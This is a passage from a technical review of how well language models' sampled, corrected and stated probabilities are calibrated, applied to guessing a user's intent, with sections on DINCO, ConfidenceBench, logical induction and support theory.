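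### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations, each combining a model, a question set and a style of answer. The models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Two of the question sets were mathematical (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two were factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples, and each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. For the factual questions, another language model extracted the core of each answer and judged which answers matched.

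Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and accuracy made no visible difference. A model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated if its samples disagree enough that its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

Many models trained further after pretraining were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Comparing three related models helps isolate the cause. The first, Mistral-7B, is a base model. The second adds supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and still uses cross-entropy loss. The third then adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that judges preferred. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.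 This result fits the theory well, though it comes from only one family of models.

Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, were poorly calibrated on the mathematical questions. Base models, which were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, became underconfident. Their sampled chains of reasoning often reached different answers, but the most common answer to a GSM8K question was almost always right. If 60% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer has a confidence of .60 and an accuracy near 1. Further-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, so one can't assume that reasoning lowers confidence.

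Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture most directly by checking whether a model can predict its own answers. They added a LoRA adapter, a small trainable add-on, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. For each GSM8K question, the adapted model had to produce final answers in the same proportions as the original model, without any intermediate steps. Testing each model with all three answer styles gave 15 cases. Where the adapted model came close to the original proportions, the original model was also well calibrated. Predictions and calibration were both worst for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

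The probe works without correct answers, so it would suit intents, where correct answers are scarce. But 15 cases from one family on one question set are weak evidence for using it that way. Much of the pattern also comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which could differ in calibration for other reasons.

### How later training narrows the samples

Training for reward could cause overconfidence. Suppose a model scores one point whenever it correctly names the user's intent, and 55% of users want formatting. The model scores highest by naming formatting every time. Its sampled confidence is then 100%, even though its answer is right only 55% of the time.

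In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often samples collapse in this way on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. With ten samples per question, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all fell in one class on 1.0% of questions, and the version trained to follow instructions did so on 28.5%. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover TruthfulQA because it differs too much from ordinary text, but the comparison between the two versions is still informative.

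In a larger run on 790 questions, Liu grouped the sampled answers by shared word pairs, and for 40% of questions all the answers fell into a single class. Grouping by embeddings raised the figure to 79%, so the result depends heavily on the clustering method. Raising the temperature to 1.5 still left 38% of questions with a single class. On such questions the sampled confidence is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

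The effect also depends on how the model was trained. In models descended from Mistral-7B, the share of questions with a single class rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In a family based on Llama 3.1, it was only 0.5% after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a DPO model also descended from Mistral-7B was badly calibrated, and 4.0% is small by comparison, so samples can evidently become misleading long before they become identical.

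Direct evidence on intents is mixed. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared eight base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The models labeled 500 requests to a voice assistant, each with one of 60 intents. The extra training worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from .173 to .066.

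However, Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence by the label's string probability, which depends on the label's length, instead of sampling answers. Their prompts also contained no worked examples, so a base model may have put much of its probability on text that isn't a label, which could explain some of the improvement. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that when models were asked to state their confidence, instruction-trained models were worse calibrated than base models whatever the chat format. A designer has to check the calibration of the particular model they plan to use.

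### Correcting phrase probabilities afterwards

Dixon's method, called a semantic map, treats phrase probabilities as measurements that may be inaccurate but can be corrected, so it doesn't rely on the model being calibrated to begin with.

In the earlier patient example, a model can describe the urgent state in two phrases. Their probabilities add up to .60, however the prompt divides that total between them. Here the model also gives .25 to "routine follow-up", .10 to "insufficient information" and .05 to everything else. The calculation has three steps.

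1. Apply the fixed map from phrases to states. This gives .60 for urgent, .25 for routine, .10 for insufficient information and .05 unmatched, under either prompt in this example.
2. Set the unmatched part aside and divide the rest by .95, which gives .63, .26 and .11.
3. Apply a correction fitted on other cases. In Dixon's invented figures, the result is .51, .48 and .01.

Step 3 corrects the probabilities by applying a linear formula to the logarithms of the ratios between them. Fitting this formula requires cases with a reference posterior, which is the correct probability of each state given the evidence, worked out without the language model.

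Step 2 can magnify errors. If mistakes in sorting and scoring the phrases total .03, Dixon's bound on the total error in the resulting probabilities is .075 when the declared states cover .80 of the model's language, and .30 when they cover only .20. An assistant whose guesses mostly fall in the catch-all should therefore distrust the relative probabilities of the cells it named.

Dixon tested the method on simulated cases with three possible states, for which the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. Two small OpenAI models each worked through 520 cases, answering with one of three fixed codes. Dixon used 240 of these cases to fit the correction and 100 to test it. The tests of rewording and order used 24 cases, and the test of contradictory evidence used 12.

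| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the right probabilities | .039 | .037 |
| Test cases covered by 90% uncertainty regions | 94% | 90% |
| Results within a preset margin after paraphrasing | 93.8% | 100% |
| Results within that margin with the evidence placed first | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Increase in divergence after removing evidence | .173 | .200 |
| Results that moved the right way after contradictory evidence | 95.8% | 100% |

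The divergence in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average of .04 is a sizable gap, roughly the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 75–25 split. Asking again wouldn't help much, because variation between repeats made up less than 2% of the squared error. The uncertainty regions worked as claimed, but they use conformal prediction, so their guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

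Paraphrasing usually had little effect, but putting the same evidence before the definitions of the states often moved the result by more than the margin. An assistant using this method would have to keep its prompt layout fixed or fit a new correction whenever the layout changed.

Before the correction, the entropy of the model's answers had essentially no correlation (−.001) with the entropy of the right probabilities. Afterwards the correlation was .742. The spread of the raw answers was therefore no guide to how much doubt was warranted here. This test used fixed codes and simulated evidence, so the result may not carry over to open-ended guesses about a user, but it is a good reason to test raw shares before using them.

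### When the shares match what users mean

The share of samples that name an intent estimates how often the model would name it. In the trivia experiments, this frequency matched how often the answer was right, at least for base models. This is plausibly because pretraining text usually states well-known facts correctly, so predicting the text is much the same as predicting the truth.

For intents, the corresponding text would be a request followed by a true account of what the person wanted. Such text exists, in support forums for example, but it may not be representative. Suppose 10% of the people who write "tidy up this script" want unused functions deleted. If 80% of them explain what they want, but only 20% of the others do, then deletion appears in .08 / (.08 + .18) = 31% of the explanations. A model that predicted this text perfectly would generate deletion as the intent in 31% of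 its samples, about three times the true rate.

The model also has to be calibrated for the users in question. A model calibrated for people who post on forums could be badly wrong about a company where an automatic tool already formats every file. Describing the company in the prompt would help only to the extent that the model had learned from text about similar companies.

If the assistant samples finished edits, they may agree even when the request is unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often arbitrarily pick one reading of an underspecified question and answer it with apparent confidence. Measures of uncertainty were lower on these questions than on questions the models got wrong.

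Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, explain how answers can hide ambiguity. Earlier methods generate several clarifications of a request, answer each one, and calculate

H(answers) − average of H(answers given one clarification),

where H is entropy. If a model runs the same formatting tool whether "tidy" means formatting or restructuring, the result is 0, even if the two readings are equally likely and the uncertainty about the request is a full bit. The measure can also be too high. Two clarifications with the same meaning may lead to different answers merely because their wording differs.

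Nahum and colleagues therefore skip the answers and group the clarifications by meaning. This detected ambiguous inputs slightly better than the answer-based methods did, with an average AUROC of .633 against .609 on three benchmarks. Both figures are modest, and neither measures whether the shares are accurate probabilities.

Their method has the model write all its clarifications in one go, each resolving the ambiguity differently, so a reading's share of the list may not match how likely it is. Asked whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, the model might list the American, Canadian and Australian bills once each. Each reading would then get a third, although most people who ask probably mean the American one. Nahum and colleagues say that the shares approximate the real distribution only if the generated clarifications are representative, and they offer an optional step in which a model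 estimates how likely each reading is. An assistant that uses the shares directly as probabilities should draw separate samples, each naming the single reading it thinks the user has in mind.

Those readings should be intent cells, because sampling divides the probability among everything the model could say. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about single words. A small model gave "airplane" a probability of only .0055 in the true sentence "A computer is not an airplane", because so many other words would also have made the sentence true.

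A small sample can also miss an unlikely answer. If a model would name deletion 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it won't name it in any of ten samples. With fifty samples, that chance falls to about 0.5%, but sampling takes five times as much compute.

No experiment described here has shown that these conditions hold for an assistant's guesses about its users. It is safer to treat the shares as Dixon treats phrase probabilities, and to fit a correction on past requests where the users' intents are known. Nobody can calculate the right probabilities for a real user, but a designer can choose the correction that gives the best logarithmic score on those intents.

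However, a correction can't restore differences that the samples have lost. Suppose two requests are equally common, and 55% of users who make the first mean formatting, compared with 90% of users who make the second. If a preference-trained model names formatting in all fifty samples for each request, any correction based only on the share of samples naming formatting must give both requests the same probability. The best choice is the average, .725, which is calibrated over the two requests together but too high for the first and too low for the second.

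## Confidence that a model states as a number

Asking a model how likely a hypothesis is takes one answer, whereas drawing fifty samples takes fifty. Asking also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden, and it gives a number for S5 ("the user wants unused functions deleted") even when no sample mentions deletion. However, the number is not guaranteed to match how often such hypotheses are true.

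### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a probability together. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100. Its prompt defines 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Another kind shows the model a finished claim and asks only for a percentage, which suits a list of hypotheses better. Some researchers instead use a verbal scale, such as seven steps from "very low" to "very high", and convert the steps to evenly spaced numbers.

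The yes-or-no method that Keeling and Street criticise is also common, and is usually called P(True). Many papers call it verbalized confidence too, although the model never writes a number.

A model's stated confidence depends on who seems to have made the claim. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six open models' confidence in the same answer when it was shown as their own and when it was shown as the user's. When the answer was shown as their own, confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher if stated as a percentage and 27 points higher if stated in words. An assistant should therefore present its hypotheses as text to be checked, rather than ask "how sure are you?" straight after guessing.

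Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave two extra instructions to models that judge other models' writing. One warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past, and the other told it to argue for both "True" and "False" before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instructions cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9% to 3.8% on a set of fact-checking tasks. Newer models, up to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their accuracy, while older ones lost some. The warning probably lowers a model's stated confidence whether or not it is too high, so it could worsen calibration in a model that is already too cautious.

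### From early findings to ConfidenceBench

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed that fine-tuning could teach a language model to write probabilities that tracked its accuracy. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were better calibrated in their stated probabilities than in their token probabilities. In 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues tested many ways of asking models for their confidence and found that the numbers were usually too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express confidence. More capable models did somewhat better.

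ConfidenceBench, a more recent test, has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four groups: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier penalty, .103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored .105.

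Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a penalty of .1875, and five models had higher penalties. This baseline is harsh for a model that can answer some of the questions. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is perfectly calibrated, yet its penalty is .67 × .33 = .22. The last column below applies this calculation to each model.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier penalty | Penalty for always stating its own accuracy |
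|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | .103 | .182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | .103 | .143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | .191 | .220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | .213 | .212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | .227 | .239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | .251 | .244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | .367 | .247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1's stated numbers were useful, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so newer models do not always state better numbers. The two leaders tied because Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's numbers better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

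### Newer models and harder questions

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved 9 problems (10.3%). Its Brier penalty was .351, compared with .25 for stating 50% every time.

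The model's stated probabilities ranked the problems much better than they matched its success rate. The AUROC was .714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Some of the overconfidence may come from selection, since the problems a model rates highly will tend to include those it has overrated.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on an easier task, asking each of them 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Its answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. When Sánchez mixed in irrelevant documents, the average confidence of such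 answers fell to 93.5% and their accuracy fell to 88.9%. The study is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than measured.

Difficulty explains much of the difference between such results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

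Vague requests are the hard questions for an assistant, so a correction fitted mostly on clear requests would leave the assistant's stated probabilities too high for vague ones such as "tidy up this script".

### Where the number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, that a model's stated probability is neither a restatement of its token probabilities nor something it computes only when asked. A language model computes a list of numbers, its internal state, for each token it reads. The researchers copied the internal state at the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had no such effect.

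A model can't look ahead in the text, so the information at that line break must have been there before the model reached the request for a rating. The internal state there also predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did. When Kumaran and colleagues disrupted the answer and restored only that position, they recovered only part of the original confidence, so other routes probably contribute too.

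The confidence that smaller models state leaves out much of this information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and was right on 57.2%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of .554, barely better than chance, while a simple classifier using the model's internal state reached up to .837.

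Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers had been correct. The planned version failed because it used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every training example had high confidence. Including the other questions raised the AUROC to .774, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Those answers were correct 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points.

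### Models that reason first

Reasoning before answering seems to help larger models. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to predict the person's age at death and state the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The correct probabilities can be calculated from life tables. Calibration error here is the gap between confidence and accuracy within each band of confidence, averaged over the bands. It averaged .037 for reasoning models and .150 for chat models, although the two groups predicted about equally well. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 also had a lower Brier penalty with standard or high reasoning effort (.117 and .121) than with low effort (.141).

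The life-table task is unusually favourable, because the question makes it obvious that a one-year window is harder to hit than a twenty-year one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models on mathematics problems, where the difficulty is less obvious. The models stated a confidence below .5 less than 5% of the time, even though many of their answers were wrong.

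Rewarding a model with a proper scoring rule did not fully solve this. The model learns only from the numbers it states in training, and the push towards or away from each number is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that almost never states .2 therefore has almost no chance to learn when .2 would be right. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve.

Their remedy is to teach the model a wider range of numbers first. Each training answer gets the target

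c* = ½ · (share of the model's answers to this question that are right) + ½ · (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, its right answers get a target confidence of .80 and its wrong ones .30. The average target is .6 × .80 + .4 × .30 = .60, so the targets separate right answers from wrong ones while keeping the average equal to the success rate. Starting from a model trained this way improved calibration for all five reward methods tested. Applying this training to guesses about a user's intent would require past requests, with several sampled guesses for each and a record of what the user wanted.

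### Confidence over a conversation

An assistant usually learns what a user wants over several messages, and its stated confidence can become less calibrated as the conversation continues. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters factual questions, then tried to talk them out of their answers in a follow-up message. The calibration error of the stated confidence rose in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from .22 to .42.

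Zhang and colleagues fixed most of this with a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal state. The network kept the error below .10 in both turns, but it requires access to that state and a set of training questions with known answers.

The experiment applies only partly to intents. A user who disputes the capital of France provides no evidence about France, but a user who says "no, I meant the logic" is the best available authority on what they meant, so the assistant should revise its probabilities. A remark such as "are you sure?" is a problem because it reveals little about the user's intent but may still change the stated probability. A designer could use one correction for the first turn and another for later turns.

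### Dividing by the confidence in rival claims

A model with little information about a subject may rate almost any claim about it as probable. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan. In separate prompts, it might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), measures this inflation and divides it out.

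The model first writes several rivals to the main claim c₀. It then rates the main claim and every rival in separate prompts, so that no rating can influence another. If f is the rating, the corrected number is

f(c₀) / β, where β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · d(c)),

and the sum runs over the rivals c. An entailment model supplies the two weights:

u(c) = 1 / Σ P(c′ entails c), over all rivals c′, including c itself

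d(c) = average of P(c₀ contradicts c) and P(c contradicts c₀).

The weight u discounts repetition, so if three rivals mean the same thing, each gets a weight of 1/3. The weight d removes rivals that could be true together with the main claim. The "max" keeps the original number unchanged when the total is below 1, since a low total may only mean that the true answer isn't on the list.

Dividing by β is right if the inflation is about the same for all claims on one subject. Wang and Stengel-Eskin can't check this directly, but they found that the total confidence over ten candidate answers tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. The last step averages the corrected number with the sampled confidence, because the two capture different information. For only 592 of 1,000 questions, one model gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to write.

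These are the results for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, with P(True) as the rating:

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the answer alone | .240 | .817 |
| Dividing by the total, without the weights | .358 | .778 |
| Dividing by the total, with the weights | .171 | .853 |
| Sampled confidence, ten samples | .236 | .785 |
| DINCO | .097 | .879 |

In the second row, dividing by a total that counts the same meaning several times gave worse numbers than not dividing. This is direct evidence against dividing by 1.80 in the original example.

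DINCO with five samples and five rivals had better calibration and AUROC than 100 samples. Going from ten samples to 100 barely helped, although 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO. On SimpleQA's harder questions, GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of .547 when it rated its answers alone, .220 with sampling and .089 with DINCO. When DINCO could use only written numbers, its error was .161, and it ranked answers worse than sampling did. With the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, dividing with the weights gave a lower calibration error than the full method (.084 against .177).

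### The three defects again

Suppose a model rates S1 to S5 separately and inflates every number by a factor of 1.6, and the entailment model correctly identifies which intent cells exclude each other. The entailment model treats deleting functions as equally likely to make code "simpler" or not, so it assigns a probability of .5 to S5 entailing S4 ("wants the code made simpler") and .5 to S5 contradicting S4.

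| | Stated | Divided by the plain total | Divided with the weights | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 (formatting, layout) | .88 | .31 | .62 | .55 |
| S3 (team's style guide) | .40 | .14 | .40 | .25 |
| S4 (simpler) | .56 | .19 | .34 | .35 |
| S5 (functions deleted) | .16 | .06 | .11 | .10 |

For S5, the rivals S1 and S2 each get a weight of one third, because S1, S2 and S3 all entail them. S3 gets full weight, because only S3 entails it. The three sentences contribute .29 + .29 + .40 = .99, fairly close to the .88 that formatting should count for. S4 contributes half of .56. Adding S5's own .16 brings the total to 1.43, so S5 gets .16 / 1.43 = .11.

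The weights almost completely correct for the double counting of paraphrases. If the assistant adds another paraphrase of S1, the probability of S5 falls only from .112 to .107, whereas with plain division it falls from .056 to .043.

They only partly fix the overlap between S1 and S3. S1 correctly no longer counts as a rival to S3, but S3 and its remaining rivals add up to only .93, so S3's inflated .40 is not reduced. Adding the missing rival, "formatting in no particular style", would bring S3 down to .28. The correction depends on the model generating the right rivals. Because each claim has its own set of rivals, S3 could even end up with a higher probability than S1.

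They don't make vague wording precise. The two values of .5 arise because the entailment model is uncertain whether deletion counts as making something "simpler". S5 would be .14 if the model were certain that it does, and .09 if it were certain that it doesn't.

When an assistant's hypotheses are about what a user wants, an ordinary entailment model would probably not label "wants the formatting cleaned up" and "wants unused functions deleted" as contradictory, because a user can want both. Then d would be close to 0, and nearly all the inflation would remain. The hypotheses have to be worded so that only one can be true, for example by starting each with "the main thing the user wants is...".

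The final averaging can also make the probability of an unlikely hypothesis too low. If the model names deletion in 10% of its samples, there is a 59% chance that none of five samples mentions it. The final score is then the average of 0 and .112, which is .056, the same figure that the bad division gave. DINCO is designed to judge the answer a model has chosen, and for a risky reading it seems safer to skip the averaging or draw many more samples.

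### One at a time, in a list or in pairs

Models give inflated numbers when they rate sentences one at a time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* had models rate all four options of each exam question separately. For the instruction-trained models in chat format, the calibration error of the stated percentages was between .41 and .71. Only a quarter of the options are right, so an error of .71 means that the average confidence was about 96% and that the four ratings for a question added up to nearly 400% on average.

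Showing the model the whole list removes the visible inconsistency but may not remove the overconfidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model can make the probabilities add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO uses as a sign of doubt. In their tests, asking for ten guesses with probabilities in one prompt improved calibration for three of six models and worsened it for the other three, compared with rating the answer alone.

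The version of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method that uses only written numbers gives a cleaner comparison. They kept the candidates from the list prompt, discarded the probabilities, had the model rate each candidate separately, and divided using the weights. The calibration error fell from .338 to .213 for GPT-4.1 and from .535 to .208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AUROC hardly changed, so the gain was in the size of the numbers, not their order. They also cite Aliakbar Nafar and colleagues, who found in 2025 that separate ratings followed by division worked better than joint ratings for estimating the probabilities in a statistical model.

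A prompt that lists the hypotheses together suits the intent cells, including the catch-all. If a model makes its probabilities for S1 to S5 add up to 1, it has itself wrongly normalized them.

Choosing between pairs avoids numbers altogether. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) argues that a model may find it hard to tell 85% from 90%, but easier to say which of two questions it is more confident about. A program then turns many such choices into scores. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes one way, borrowed from chess ratings. Every item starts with 1,000 points, and the expected chance that item i beats item j is

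P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Sⱼ − Sᵢ)/K)),

where S is an item's score and K is a constant. After each choice the winner gains K · (1 − P(i wins)) points and the loser drops by the same amount, so surprising results move the scores more. Both papers compare confidence across different questions, so they offer no direct evidence about rival readings of one request.

The scores also aren't probabilities. If a model always prefers S1 to both S4 and S5, its choices show the order, but not that one gap is .20 and the other .45. The final step in the chess method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 100, so the lowest item always gets 0. On this list that would be S5, the riskiest reading.

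## Consistency between the probabilities of related sentences

Coherent probabilities must be equal for sentences that describe the same event, such as "the user wants the formatting cleaned up" and "the user wants the layout tidied." If two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities.

Coherence also requires the law of total probability. For any sentence X and any partition,

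P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z), summed over the cells z.

Let X be "the user would accept a generic reformatting". Suppose the assistant gives X a probability of .9 if the user has no particular style in mind, .4 if they want the team's style, .3 if they want restructuring or deletion, and .2 if they want anything else. Weighting these by the cell probabilities gives .27 + .10 + .09 + .03 + .01 = .50. If the assistant answers .70 when asked about X directly, then its five cell probabilities, five conditional probabilities, and direct answer can't all be right.

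A reasoner can follow these rules only if it knows how the sentences are related. Entailment models often misjudge these relations in English, and the difficulty would remain even if every sentence had a precise meaning. For a script with fixed inputs, the code determines whether the sentence "running this script never calls the function parse_old" is true, so a coherent reasoner that has the code must give the sentence a probability of 0 or 1. But no program can determine this for every possible script. An assistant that hasn't finished analyzing the code has good reason to be unsure, but this strict standard counts it as incoherent if it gives any probability between 0 and 1.

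### Probabilities on logical sentences

Logicians took up the subject in the middle of the twentieth century. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) traces it to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits Gaifman with first formalising coherence. For sentences of a formal language, the requirements are that equivalent sentences have the same probability, that every theorem has probability 1, and that for any sentences A and B

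P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The idea of intent cells can be extended to complete descriptions of how things might be, each of which makes every sentence either true or false without contradiction. A coherent assignment divides a total probability of 1 among these descriptions, and a sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the descriptions in which it is true.

Gaifman also dealt with general claims, such as "every function passes its test". If every function has a name, the probability that the first n functions all pass cannot rise as n grows. The probability of the general claim must equal the limit of these probabilities.

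The requirement about theorems is the difficult one because it covers theorems that nobody has proved yet, and no program can meet it for arithmetic. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a program that keeps revising its probabilities and becomes coherent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* objects that coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities at any finite stage. The program might not give a sensible probability to a claim about a computation until it has run the computation, when the probability is no longer needed.

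### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the requirement in a more useful way. It treats the probability of a sentence as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell these shares while a separate process slowly publishes proofs. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

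Traders can profit from incoherent prices. If two equivalent sentences cost $.55 and $.40, a trader can sell the first and buy the second. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps $.15 whether or not the sentences are true. If the price of a theorem stayed at $.95 forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain about $.05 on each. Garrabrant's algorithm sets each day's prices so that a growing pool of traders could together gain almost nothing.

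The market also has to value shares in sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on a proof, the price would measure how likely the sentence was to be provable. If neither a sentence nor its negation could be proved, shares in both would then be worth nothing. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares in every "propositionally consistent world", an assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the proofs so far. In each such world, exactly one of a sentence and its negation pays $1, so their prices should add up to about $1.

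Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to coherent limits. More usefully, the prices become reasonable before proofs are found, because a trader who spots a pattern can profit from it early. The prices on any given day may still be incoherent, as long as no efficient trader can exploit this forever.

The algorithm is far too slow for an assistant to use. The guarantees also concern the long run and depend on a supply of proofs, which will never include a proof that S1 and S2 mean the same thing. But the criterion suggests a reasonable standard for a designer, which is to remove the inconsistencies that a quick check can find without requiring the assistant to know every relation between its sentences.

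### Probability attached to descriptions

Logical induction keeps coherence as an ideal. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, instead describes how people judge probability. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to events, so a person can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities even when they know the descriptions are equivalent.

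The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is "support", the strength of the evidence that the judge finds for a description. If a description lists mutually exclusive parts, their supports add up. A description that names only the whole gets at most that much:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) = s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Spelling out a hypothesis, or "unpacking" it, therefore tends to raise its judged probability. Unpacking the alternative lowers it.

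In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two other conditions. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their numbers should add up to 100%. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but on the long list the three added conditions and "none of the above" totalled 69%. Gastroenteritis averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

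In a second test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living one to ten years, or living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

People do not seem to overrate every hypothesis they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students how likely the same man was to survive his stay in hospital, and others how likely he was to die there. The average answers were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. A general tendency to overrate would have pushed the total above 100%. The formula predicts a total of 100%, because with only two possibilities the two ratios must add up to 1.

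The wording also affected decisions. Medical students read about a patient with a fever and headache, and 32% would have ordered a brain scan when the text named five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

### Partition dependence

A second possible explanation for the gastroenteritis figures is that the doctors leaned toward equal probabilities. These would be 33% on a list of three and 17% on a list of six, close to the 31% and 16% that the doctors gave. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that people start by giving every event on the list an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the possibilities are divided up, an effect called "partition dependence".

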